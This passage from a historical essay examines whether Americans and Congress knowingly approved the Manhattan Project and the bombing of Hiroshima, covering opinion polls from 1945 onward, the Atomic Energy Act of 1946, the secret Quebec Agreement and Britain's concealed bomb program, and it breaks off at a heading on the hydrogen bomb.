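The public also did not know that some of the project's scientists had objected. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. In July Leo Szilard, another physicist there, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had learned the detailed surrender terms and refused them. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that summer, only 15 percent favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, according to JF Ptak Science Books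 (2008). Another choice was a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new opportunity to surrender.

Not every scientist agreed with the dissenters. In a report reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson's four scientific advisers wrote that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous" and that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war." Edward Teller refused to support Szilard's petition because he did not think it was his place to say how the military should use the weapon. But he told Szilard that he felt entitled to fight the secrecy, and that the important thing was to get the facts before the people.

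The Franck Report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946, with some passages removed. The Army classified Szilard's petition, and the public could not read it for more than a decade.

The public also judged the bomb without knowing that in July 1945 American codebreakers were reading cables in which the Japanese foreign minister sought Soviet help in ending the war but rejected unconditional surrender. It is still debatable how much this would have mattered to the public. *70 years since Hiroshima* (Cambridge University Press, 2015), a defense of Truman, quotes the historian J. Samuel Walker as concluding that recent research has gravely undermined the claim that Japan would have surrendered if it could keep its emperor. The cables might therefore have strengthened support for the bombing.

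Truman misled listeners about Germany. A late draft of his radio address justified building the bomb by claiming that the enemy had been "close to finding it," and he kept a similar line in the version he delivered. But by the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, described this in a 1947 book.

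### The first verdict

Gallup asked Americans in August 1945, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Eighty-five percent approved, 10 percent disapproved and 5 percent had no opinion. Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to 10–15 August, but a later Gallup article attributes the result to a poll of 24–29 August. If the earlier dates are right, many respondents would have answered before Japan surrendered on 14 August, and none could have read an eyewitness report by an American correspondent in Hiroshima.

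The interviewer mentioned "cities," so the 85 percent approved of bombing cities, whatever Truman had told them about a military base. The interviewer did not ask them to choose between bombing cities and an alternative.

*Fortune* magazine offered them a choice in a survey by the pollster Elmo Roper, released on 30 November. Jackson (1945), in *The Quarter's Polls*, gives the results:

- 4.5 percent thought the United States should not have used any atomic bombs.
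- 13.8 percent would have dropped one on an unpopulated region first, and one on a city only if Japan had not surrendered.
- 53.5 percent would have used the two bombs on cities, as the government did.
- 22.7 percent would have quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender.
- 5.5 percent did not know.

This poll is better evidence of considered approval than the Gallup figure. People had more time to read about the bomb before answering, and the second option was close to what Franck's committee had proposed, although few respondents could have heard of his report. More than three-quarters still endorsed what the government had done or wanted more of it. Those who wished for many more bombs probably would not have changed their minds after reading the target committee's minutes.

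Others might have changed their minds if they had known more about Japan. In the same survey, 53.2 percent thought Japan would have held out for at least six more months without the bomb. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), the government's study of the air war, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without it. Many historians think the study was overconfident, but if it was right, a majority of the public had overestimated the main benefit of the bombing they were approving.

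Approving of the bomb's use was also different from being glad it existed. In a Gallup poll released on 1 December, 34 percent wished nobody had discovered the atomic bomb, while 52 percent were glad of the discovery.

### How later generations answered

Gallup asked its question again in the 1990s. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports a survey of 5,044 adults. Sagan and Sinclair repeated the *Fortune* question with 2,000 people in *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2024).

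| Date | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 1945 | Approve of using the bomb on Japanese cities? | 85% approve, 10% disapprove | Gallup |
| July 1990 | The same, "looking back" | 53% approve, 41% disapprove | Gallup |
| July 1995 | The same | 59% approve, 35% disapprove | Gallup |
| July 2005 | The same | 57% approve, 38% disapprove | Gallup |
| 2015 | Was using the bomb justified? | 56% yes, 34% no | Pew Research Center |
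| June 2024 | *Fortune*'s choices | 36.7% no bombs, 20.9% demonstration first, 19.4% two bombs on cities | Sagan and Sinclair |
| June 2025 | Was using the bomb justified? | 35% yes, 31% no, 33% not sure | Pew Research Center |

The polls in this table cannot show that people withdrew their approval after learning the truth, because they surveyed different people each time. Almost everyone who answered Pew's 2025 poll was a child in 1945 or not yet born. In 2005, 63 percent of people aged 50 and older approved, compared with 53 percent of younger adults, so part of the decline in approval probably came from one generation replacing another. Pew also offered "not sure" as an explicit answer in 2025 but not in 2015, which makes the apparent 21-point fall over those ten years unreliable.

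Sagan and Sinclair tested how firm these opinions were. They reminded respondents who had rejected any use of the bomb that Japan had refused to surrender after a warning, then asked these respondents what they would do next. Of this group, 45.8 percent chose to end the war and let Japan keep its government, while others moved to a demonstration or to conventional bombing. Of those who had first wanted a demonstration, 82 percent accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities once they were told it had failed. By the end, 51 percent of all respondents had chosen some kind of attack on cities.

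These answers are evidence that opinion about the bomb depends on which facts people have in mind. The reminder increased support for attacking cities, so learning more about 1945 does not necessarily make Americans more critical. Scholars also disagree, though in a survey reported in Lindsay's *The Bombing of Hiroshima* (2026), members of a society of foreign-policy historians ranked the bombing as the fifteenth-worst decision in the history of American foreign policy.

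The decline in approval shows only that a large majority in 1945 does not bind later Americans to the same opinion. Their doubt does not prove that the first respondents were deceived, since many of them were angry at Japan, relieved that the war was over, and quite willing to see cities burn.

### How officials defended the decision

*The Historiography of Hiroshima* (2025) traces early criticism of the bombing from pacifists and religious critics in August 1945 to Norman Cousins and Thomas Finletter, who argued in the *Saturday Review of Literature* in mid-1946 that the government had used the bomb to limit Soviet influence in East Asia. Their article appeared before the government's supporters had published a full defense.

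John Hersey's "Hiroshima" reached many more people. It filled the entire feature section of The New Yorker of 31 August 1946 (Mitchell 2021). Hersey followed six survivors through the explosion and the weeks after it, and described the radiation sickness that Groves had made light of. He showed what the bomb did to people, which the aerial photographs had left out, without arguing about whether the bombing was necessary. The article appeared a year after 85 percent of Americans had approved of the bombing.

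The best-known defense came in February 1947, when Stimson, by then retired, published "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb" in Harper's Magazine. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had asked for it because he worried that critics were winning over teachers and students. Conant had helped direct the wartime research and sat on the Interim Committee. He approached Harvey Bundy, Stimson's wartime assistant, and Bundy's son McGeorge did much of the drafting, though the article appeared under Stimson's name alone.

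Stimson wrote that advisers had carefully considered the alternatives, that he had been told an invasion might cost more than a million American casualties, and that the bomb was the "least abhorrent choice." He disclosed much new information, including the Interim Committee's recommendations and his removal of Kyoto from the target list. Historians have since corrected or qualified his account on several points.

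- The casualty figure. Most of the military planners' estimates that historians have found from the summer of 1945 are much lower. But the correction can go too far. American Heritage describes a memorandum that former President Herbert Hoover wrote at Truman's request in May 1945, warning that an invasion could cost 500,000 to 1,000,000 American lives.
- The alternatives. The Interim Committee discussed a demonstration only briefly, mostly over lunch on 31 May. Officials never formally chose between the bomb and an invasion, and were preparing for both.
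- The Soviet Union. Stimson left out how much it had figured in his thinking. His diary shows that in July 1945 he urged Truman to spare Kyoto partly because bombing it might turn the Japanese toward the Russians after the war.

Mitchell reports in *Did Truman Ever Read John Hersey's Hiroshima?* that Truman and his aides ordered changes to an MGM film about the bomb, including an expensive retake, to strengthen the case for using it. Truman also described the bombing as his own terrible decision. The National Security Archive (2017) judges that he claimed more responsibility than the records support, since he had mainly agreed to plans that Stimson, Groves and others had already made.

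### Did Truman know what he was approving?

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman never really decided to use the bomb, and that he probably thought Hiroshima was a military base until two days after its destruction. Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference," and Wellerstein considers this close to the truth in *What You May Not Know About Truman*.

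Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, and at Potsdam he pressed Truman to agree. Wellerstein thinks Stimson contrasted the old capital with Hiroshima so strongly that Truman believed he was choosing a military base over a city. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that "the target will be a purely military one," and that soldiers and sailors would be the target, "not women and children."

The drafts of Truman's radio address fit this account. The second draft was the first to call Hiroshima "purely a military base," and it adds that the United States had not wanted to destroy the lives of women and children. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. The word "purely" is still in the fifth draft, but Truman did not use it on the air the next evening. On 10 August he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because he disliked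 the idea of killing "all those kids."

Wellerstein also told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no record from the time showing that Truman saw the strike order, which Stimson and Marshall approved. He thinks the attack on Nagasaki surprised Truman. According to Wellerstein's book, a sample announcement that officials had given Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as a target.

Some evidence suggests that Truman may have known the bomb would kill civilians. On 6 June Stimson told him that he did not want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities, and that he feared the Air Force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon's strength would not be apparent. Truman laughed and said he understood. If he did, he had reason to suspect that the weapon was meant for a built-up area. The Interim Committee had recommended targeting a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and if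 Stimson passed this on in those words, Truman had heard that civilians would die. Wellerstein answers that Stimson's notes never show him doing so.

Truman's letter to Senator Richard Russell on 9 August is harder to interpret. He regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and promised not to do it until it was absolutely necessary. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein takes this to mean that Truman did not yet know he had already done it. But in Wellerstein's own later chronology, Truman had seen the photograph the day before, so the letter could equally be an evasion.

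Mitchell (2014) takes the less charitable view that Truman took care to present Hiroshima as a military base. A president announcing mass death had an obvious motive to mislead the public. But Truman's journal counts against this reading, because he had little reason to deceive himself in private two weeks before the attack, unless he was already writing for posterity.

Reviewers have largely accepted Wellerstein's argument about Truman. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls it the book's most original and provocative. Lauder, a former CIA official, finds it a strong case in *The Burden of the Bomb* and describes Truman as "deciding without actually choosing." Wellerstein wrote in 2018 that his evidence was not at all conclusive. The claim that Truman mostly let existing plans go ahead is well supported. It is also plausible that he mistook a city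 for a base, and this is probably the best explanation of the journal and the drafts, but it rests on a few documents that can be read in other ways.

### What the public approved

Even if Truman knew as little about Hiroshima as Wellerstein argues, that does not by itself invalidate the public's approval of the bombing. By mid-August, a newspaper reader knew more about Hiroshima than Truman had on the morning of the attack. The public could therefore approve his decision knowingly, just as a client can knowingly accept a contract that his agent signed without reading.

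The mistake also matters because many people who approved of the bombing presumably trusted that the president had weighed the lives of Hiroshima's residents against the lives he hoped to save. On Wellerstein's account he had not, because he did not know he had that choice to make. The officials who did know, such as Groves and Stimson, were unelected. Learning that the one elected official responsible had not understood the choice could well have changed a reasonable person's opinion of how the government made the decision, even if it did not change their opinion of the bombing.

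If Truman did understand, he knowingly gave the public a false description of the target while they were forming their opinion of the bombing. That would be a stronger reason to withdraw approval than an honest mistake. Gallup asked its respondents about cities, however, so they were not misled on that point.

The same facts mattered more to some of the four wartime decisions than to others, so Americans could make an informed judgment of some sooner. The spending came first. By the end of August 1945 they knew the total and what it had bought, and members of Congress could ask how the War Department had hidden it. They could also judge Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb, which he had made when a German weapon was a serious fear. They had to wait until about 1947, when Goudsmit published what his mission had found, to properly judge the decision to continue after that fear had gone.

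By the autumn of 1946, Hersey's article and the Bombing Survey were in print, and the public could judge what the bomb had done to cities. People still lacked the records they needed to judge the decision to use it. Even after Stimson's article, they had no access to the target committee's minutes, Szilard's petition or the Japanese cables. Important records began to come out only in the 1960s, by which time Stimson and Marshall were dead and Truman had long since left office. The approval of 1945 was real, and much of it might have survived full disclosure, but it was given without the information needed to judge whether to destroy Hiroshima.

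Postwar control of the bomb was still undecided, so people could influence it as well as judge it. The public had firm opinions about it and some awareness of the difficulty. In a Gallup poll released in October 1945, 71 percent wanted the United States to keep the secret of making the bomb rather than put it under United Nations control, yet 65 percent expected other nations to develop bombs. The public did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had already made private agreements about postwar control.

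## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 approved, changed and left undecided

Congress took up postwar control of the bomb in October 1945, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act ten months later. The act was the closest Congress came to publicly ratifying the Manhattan Project. Members debated it openly, scientists and citizens' groups lobbied over it, and both houses voted on it after the bomb had become public knowledge. But members were deciding who should run atomic energy from then on, and they knew nothing about the agreements Roosevelt and Churchill had already made on it.

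### The War Department's bill

The first bill began within the wartime project, where members of Stimson's Interim Committee were planning legislation before the bombing. Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, a private attorney, worked with them on the text, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress for a law, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill, which became known as the May-Johnson bill.

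The fight that followed was more complicated than the contest between civilians and soldiers that popular accounts often describe. The May-Johnson bill would also have put atomic energy under a commission, with nine part-time members and a full-time administrator and deputy. Its chief defenders included Bush and Conant, both civilians. Its opponents objected that military officers could hold the top posts. Part-time commissioners would also have had trouble supervising a full-time administrator, whether military or civilian.

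May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, which held a single day of hearings on 9 October. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Congress had reason to hurry, because the project had no settled legal basis for peacetime and workers were leaving its plants. But members would have decided the future of atomic energy after hearing only from the people who had run the project in secret, much as the seven legislators did in 1944.

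### The scientists' revolt

The scientists who had built the bomb disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. Many of their colleagues at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. They had put up with compartmentalization during the war but thought peacetime research needed a free exchange of results. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which ran to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

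Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the one-day limit on hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." According to TIME's *The Guilty Men*, some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October.

Szilard brought the committee a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The scientists warned that the new officials would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review," because security rules could hide the actions that people wanted to criticize. Engel had faced this problem in February 1945, when he could not object to a program that the War Department would not describe to him.

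In November the scientists formed a federation, with a small Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, supported their demand for civilian control. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California also supported it, arguing that "the American people must know more before their representatives act."

The scientists campaigned mostly about the future, concentrating on who would control research and who would hold the weapons. Szilard had tried to stop the use of the bomb on Japan, and Urey wanted a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, but the movement did not ask Congress to judge the bombing of Hiroshima. Focusing on the future was sensible politics, since Congress could still change it, but it meant that the people best placed to demand an official verdict on the bombing used their influence for other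 purposes.

Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held the bill up in the Senate with a parliamentary maneuver. The full House never voted on it, although the National WWII Museum says it "sailed through the House." By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

### McMahon's bill and the spy case

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. With Condon advising them, the members spent most of November and December studying nuclear physics and its possible uses before they saw a bill. The senators briefed in 1944 had a single meeting to learn the subject.

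McMahon introduced his substitute on 20 December. It provided for five full-time commissioners, gave the military no formal role, and protected the publication of basic science. Groves disliked almost all of it. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* reports that he considered the security weak and the military presence too small, and that he objected to civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people than full-time ones.

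Truman (1946), in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, supported the main features of the new bill. He wanted a commission "composed exclusively of civilians," though he did not mean to exclude former officers, and he preferred that it have three members. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb. He also asked Congress to protect independent research, and said the hearings had given the people a clearer view of the problem.

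The White House released the letter on 2 February. Later that month the Canadian government announced that it had detained suspected Soviet spies. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about a spy network. One of the network's sources was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian branch of the atomic project and had given Soviet agents information and small samples of uranium.

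The case made openness much harder to defend, though it was a poor argument for military control because the spying had taken place under wartime security. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military board to work with the commission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). An early version of the proposal would have let the board take up anything it thought related to the common defense and security. After public protests, the senators limited the board to military applications.

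Senators also added stricter rules on information. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill's House sponsor, Douglas, answered the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb by arguing that America's advantage in weapons could only be temporary, while free research might preserve its lead in science. Most senators seem to have been more cautious. TIME's *All Over Again* reports that McMahon's committee agreed that the United States should keep the secret, although scientists insisted that there was none. The committee argued mainly about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

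The Senate passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 to 79, according to Surf Wiki. The House version reserved a seat on the commission for the military. TIME reported then that senators led by Vandenberg rejected this in the conference between the two houses, and the House backed down. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
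|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator | Five full-time members | Five full-time civilians, confirmed by the Senate |
| Military's role | Officers could hold top posts | No formal role | A liaison committee, and an officer in charge of the weapons division |
| Custody of weapons | The commission, which an officer could run | The civilian commission | The commission, unless the president orders delivery to the armed forces |
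| Research | Broad commission powers over it | Independent research protected | Support for private research, but a government monopoly on fissionable material |
| Secrecy | Security rules set by the commission | Basic science open, with some technical information secret | "Restricted data" secret unless the commission releases it |
| Penalties | Up to ten years and $100,000 | Those of the existing Espionage Act | Up to death, if the offender intended to injure the United States |

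The final Act is closer to McMahon's bill in the top three rows of the table, but on secrecy and penalties it is closer to the War Department's bill and in some respects harsher. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry Wellerstein began in The President and the Bomb, attributes the heavy punishments to last-minute changes that thwarted some of the scientists' goals.

### What the Act took over

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) required the president to transfer to the new Atomic Energy Commission all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants that made them, and the related contracts, patents and technical information. The commission took charge on 1 January 1947. People the Army had cleared for secret work could keep their access until the FBI investigated them.

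The Act required the president to approve bomb production at least once a year. It also let him order the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought the country's defense required. According to Wellerstein's entry, this clause is about custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons. He therefore rejects the common claim that it is the only statutory basis for the president's power to launch them. The Act does not govern when or against whom the United States may use nuclear weapons.

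Congress was much more careful about civilian uses. Before the commission could license a commercial use of atomic energy, such as generating electric power, it had to prepare a report on the social, political, economic and international effects. The president then had to send the report to Congress, which had ninety days in session to consider it. The president did not have to wait for Congress before ordering more bombs or using one.

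The Act based its rules on information on a new legal category, restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. This is the origin of the "born secret" rule, under which information in these fields stayed secret unless the commission released it. Ordinarily, an official has to decide to make a document secret.

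Anyone who disclosed or acquired restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, but only if a jury recommended it. Anyone who disclosed the data with reason to believe it would be used to help a foreign nation could get up to ten years in prison.

Congress also continued to allow secret spending, though in a more honest form. Later appropriation acts could set aside sums that the commission could account for by its own certification alone. Members who voted for this money would not learn exactly what it bought, just as they had not learned what "Expediting Production" meant, but they would know from the law that they were funding atomic energy and that some of the details would stay hidden.

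### Whether organizing the future approves the past

The Act can reasonably be read as ratifying the Manhattan Project. By 1946 members of Congress knew what the project had cost and what it had done. They could have closed the plants or disclaimed the Army's contracts, but they kept everything and provided for making more bombs. Similarly, people who take over a business knowing how its founders built it, and keep running it the same way, seem to accept it as their own.

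What Congress did in 1946 looks more like adoption, as the term is used in company law, than ratification. A new company sometimes takes over a contract that its founders made before it existed. American courts often call this adoption, and the company is bound from the day it adopts the contract, without being treated as having authorized it at the start. Congress could have ratified the project, since it had existed in 1942. Instead, it accepted responsibility for the plants and the arsenal from 1946 on and did not rule on how they had come to exist.

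The test of specificity supports this reading. When Congress wanted to approve the Philippine duties in 1906, it named them and declared them "legalized and ratified." The Act of 1946 has no such language about the bomb, and it mentions the Army's atomic project only in passing, in provisions on matters such as property, mining claims and security clearances. The closest it comes to judging the bomb is in the opening section: "The significance of the atomic bomb for military purposes is evident." Even someone who thought the bombing of Hiroshima was a crime could have agreed with that statement about the bomb's military importance.

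The two justices who disagreed about funding the camps for Japanese Americans would probably have disagreed about the Act too. Under Justice Douglas's strict test, the Act approved a government monopoly on atomic energy and the making of more bombs, but no earlier decisions. Justice Roberts's looser test would support finding that Congress accepted the decision to build the bomb, since it knew the facts and chose to keep making bombs. Neither justice's reasoning extends to the decision to bomb cities, because Congress could keep the weapon without approving of how it had been used.

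Whether Congress had a real choice depends on the wartime decision. It could no longer undo the spending of two billion dollars or the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it could still decide almost everything about postwar control. Members could leave the bomb with the Army or hand it to civilians, free research or restrict it, and prepare for an international authority or make one harder to create. They wrote into the Act that any later international arrangement approved by Congress would override it, and that the legislation would need revision "from time to time." On postwar control, the Act was prior authorization, since Congress approved it before the commission began work, and it was much better authorization than the seven legislators gave in 1944.

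The House's vote of 265 to 79 for the Act also does not show whether members approved of the bombing. Rejecting the Act would have left the weapons with the Army for the time being, so even a member horrified by Hiroshima had good reason to vote for it. Most of the public had approved of the bombing in August 1945, and members may well have agreed, but Congress never voted on a motion to approve or regret it.

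### The agreement Congress did not know about

While Congress was writing the Act, a few American officials knew that the United States had already promised to share atomic work with Britain. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) recounts that Britain's representative in Washington told London in April 1945 that the Americans would soon need its views. Churchill initialed his approval on 1 July. He and Roosevelt had also agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. The U.S. State Department later summarized this promise in its files.

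The Act made that promise almost impossible to keep. It barred the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also prohibited exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Only a treaty approved by the Senate or an international agreement that Congress approved later could override these rules. The wartime agreements were neither, and members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the Act.

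With the war over, the officials who kept silent no longer had the excuse they had in 1943, because telling a few members of the Senate committee in private would not have helped Germany or Japan. They still had some reason for discretion, since Britain and the United States were buying uranium from the Belgian Congo under arrangements that publicity might have upset. But the agreements bore directly on a bill before Congress, and a senator deciding whether to forbid cooperation with Britain would have wanted to know that a president had promised it.

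The Act eventually forced the disclosure. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." On 30 December 1946, two days before the commission took over, its first chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote to the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asking the State Department to tell the committees about the agreements. When nothing happened, he asked Under Secretary Dean Acheson, also without result. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, which contains several chapters of the commission's official history, describes the months that followed.

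In January 1947 the commissioners told a British diplomat, Roger Makins, that the arrangements for buying uranium had to be disclosed soon. One of them, Lewis Strauss, read parts of the Act aloud to him. Yet on 12 March, when Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey because Britain could no longer pay for it, the senators most concerned with atomic energy still did not know about the arrangements, and even Truman did not fully understand what the United States had agreed to.

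On 5 May the commission briefed the committee in a room separated from a public corridor only by a curtained swinging door. Members heard that American plants depended on ore from the Congo and that half of it was going to Britain. Senator Tom Connally was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make the bomb. A week later Acheson told the committee about the consent clause.

Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, the Iowa Republican who chaired the committee, were outraged that Britain held a veto over the use of the American bomb. In August Hickenlooper wrote to George Marshall, now secretary of state, that the agreement was "intolerable." For almost four years the British prime minister had had a formal say in the use of the weapon, which no member of Congress had ever had.

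The two senators wanted to give Britain financial help only if it gave up its share of the ore. State Department officials resisted because they feared that such a bargain would wreck the European aid program if it became public. In November Vandenberg told them that he would not accept any arrangement that required the United States even to consult another country before using the bomb.

On 7 January 1948 the three wartime partners, the United States, Britain and Canada, approved a new arrangement, the modus vivendi, which ended the consent clause. The United States would receive the Congo's ore for 1948 and 1949 and exchange information with the other two countries in nine technical fields. The commission's lawyers argued that the Act allowed such exchanges if they advanced America's common defense and security. This was a generous reading of the law, which most people took to forbid them.

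In this case legislators refused to ratify a secret wartime decision. They knew the material facts while the consent clause was still in force, and their objection helped to end it. It is hard to say whether Congress would have written a different Act if it had known these facts in 1946. It might have made an exception for Britain, but the senators' reaction suggests that it might also have attacked the clause sooner.

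The remedy was also kept secret from the public. The negotiators recorded the new arrangement in committee minutes to avoid having to register it with the United Nations. Hickenlooper and Vandenberg read the documents hours before the three governments approved them. Their full committee had heard about the plans in December and raised no objection. Consent still came from a small group sworn to secrecy, although the law now gave that group a claim to be informed.

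### How many bombs there were

Members of Congress voted on custody of the stockpile without knowing its size, which was among the government's most closely guarded secrets. The United States had roughly ten atomic bombs in the summer of 1946. The number mattered because a senator who imagined hundreds might have thought the country could safely wait for an international agreement, while one who knew there were ten might have worried more about production or bargained differently with the Soviet Union.

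Some members of the congressional committee preferred not to know atomic secrets. The Senate's hearings on the first commissioners opened on 27 January 1947, nearly four weeks after the commissioners had taken charge. Vandenberg objected that day to "a single closed door" between the commission and either the military or the congressional committee. The next day he softened this and hoped that committee members "would never know any of the atomic secrets" (Hewlett and Duncan 1972, *Atomic Shield*). McMahon was not ready to give up his right to any information he might need.

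Vandenberg had a practical reason for his preference, since a number known to eighteen legislators and their staff is more likely to leak. But like any principal who knowingly approves without the facts, he took the risk of being wrong, and he could hardly have complained later that the commission had kept the figure from him. The rest of Congress had a better excuse, because most members had no way to ask for the figure. In 1949 McMahon was still complaining publicly that Congress had to make decisions about the arsenal without knowing its size.

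### A correction or a continuation

Supporters of the Act can point out that it replaced a project run on trust with an agency that had legal duties. The Senate confirmed the commissioners. The commission had to report to Congress every January and July, and people it harmed could take it to court under the general law on administrative agencies. The joint committee could summon witnesses and demand documents, which Engel could not do on his own in 1945. The Quebec episode shows that these duties had some force. Lilienthal pressed for disclosure because the law required it, and legislators learned of the Quebec agreement, which two presidents had kept from them, within five months of the commission taking over.

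Critics can answer that civilians went on doing what the Army had done. At his confirmation hearing, Lilienthal said the commission's main responsibility for the moment was to make atomic energy a weapon of war. A military officer ran its weapons division. Patterson, now secretary of war, arranged for Groves to join the military liaison committee, although Lilienthal doubted that the project's former head should help supervise his successors. The president alone still decided how many bombs to make. The act's restricted data provisions also gave wartime secrecy a permanent legal basis, which compartmentalization had lacked because it was only an Army practice.

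Each side is right about a different kind of secrecy. The Act made it harder for the executive branch to keep secrets from Congress, or at least from the eighteen members of the joint committee, but it did much less to inform the public. In 1947 a citizen could name the commissioners and read their reports, which was an improvement on 1944, but could not find out how many weapons the commission held or what the president planned to do with them. Those gaps mattered again when officials debated the hydrogen bomb.

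The scientists' main victory, civilian custody of the weapons, did not last. Under Truman, the commission kept almost the whole stockpile because officials feared the military might use it prematurely. According to Wellerstein's entry, the armed forces obtained nearly all of it from Eisenhower's presidency onward. Congress did not have to vote on this change, because the Act of 1946 already allowed the president to order it.

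## Whether refusal was possible: later verdicts on secret programs

The Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American atomic work, which helped push the British government into secretly deciding to build its own bomb. That bomb is one of several later programs that legislators and voters judged only after officials had committed the country to them. Comparing these programs helps show whether a different verdict on the Manhattan Project was ever likely. If people asked to judge secret programs always approve, or if no one loses anything when they refuse, the approval of August 1945 is weak evidence that anyone weighed the decision.

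### Britain's two bombs

Clement Attlee's Labour government began work on a bomb before it formally decided to make one. In December 1945 a small committee of ministers authorized a reactor at Windscale to produce plutonium. In October 1946, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the committee argued over a plant to enrich uranium. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, objected that the economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it," and he prevailed.

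On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers met as a new committee and authorized work on the weapon itself. The committee never met again. Dalton and Cripps, the spending ministers, were not there. A post on the UK government's history blog, *What's the Context?* (2022), calls their absence no coincidence.

Parliament heard about the bomb sixteen months later, on 12 May 1948, when George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether modern weapons were making adequate progress. The minister of defence, A. V. Alexander, replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed." When Jeger asked for more information, Alexander said that giving it would not be in the public interest. The exchange takes up less than a page of the official record of debates (Hansard, 1948). In July 1949 another Labour member, Emrys Hughes, asked what more the government would spend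 on the bomb. Alexander had nothing to add and sent him a copy of the 1948 answer (Hansard, 1949).

Members still had time to refuse, since Britain did not test a bomb until 3 October 1952, but few seem to have wanted to. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told the Commons in November 1945 that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. But members could not weigh the cost, because the government had hidden it. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, when Churchill returned to office in 1951 he was amazed at how successfully Attlee's ministers had concealed a £100 million budget from Parliament.

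His amazement did not lead to reform. In October 1952 Hughes asked what Churchill would do to give Parliament more control over such spending. Churchill answered that he was "content to be guided by the precedent created by the previous Government" (Hansard, 1952). Another member pointed out that the current year's estimates for the Ministry of Supply included exactly £100 million, which anyone could have looked up. That was a fair reply about one year's budget, but Hughes was asking about money already spent. Robert Jackson feared that judges would turn emergency measures into precedents, and here a prime minister did so with another party's secret budget, without any court being involved.

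Churchill was somewhat more open about the hydrogen bomb. His cabinet approved it on 26 July 1954, after some ministers had complained that nobody had consulted them, and the government announced it the following February. When the House debated it on 1 March 1955, he praised Attlee's initiative on the atomic bomb and said he had "tried to live up to" Attlee's standard (Hansard, 1955). The debate came just over seven months after the cabinet's decision and more than two years before Britain tested a thermonuclear device.

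Churchill was less forthcoming about the war. When he was asked in April 1954 when Britain had ratified the Quebec Agreement, he answered that he could not have revealed such a secret matter to Parliament, and so "the question of ratification did not arise" (Hansard (1954)). Secrecy explains why he did not ask Parliament to approve the agreement in 1943, but not why no government did so between Japan's surrender and January 1948, while it was still in force.

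### The American hydrogen bomb

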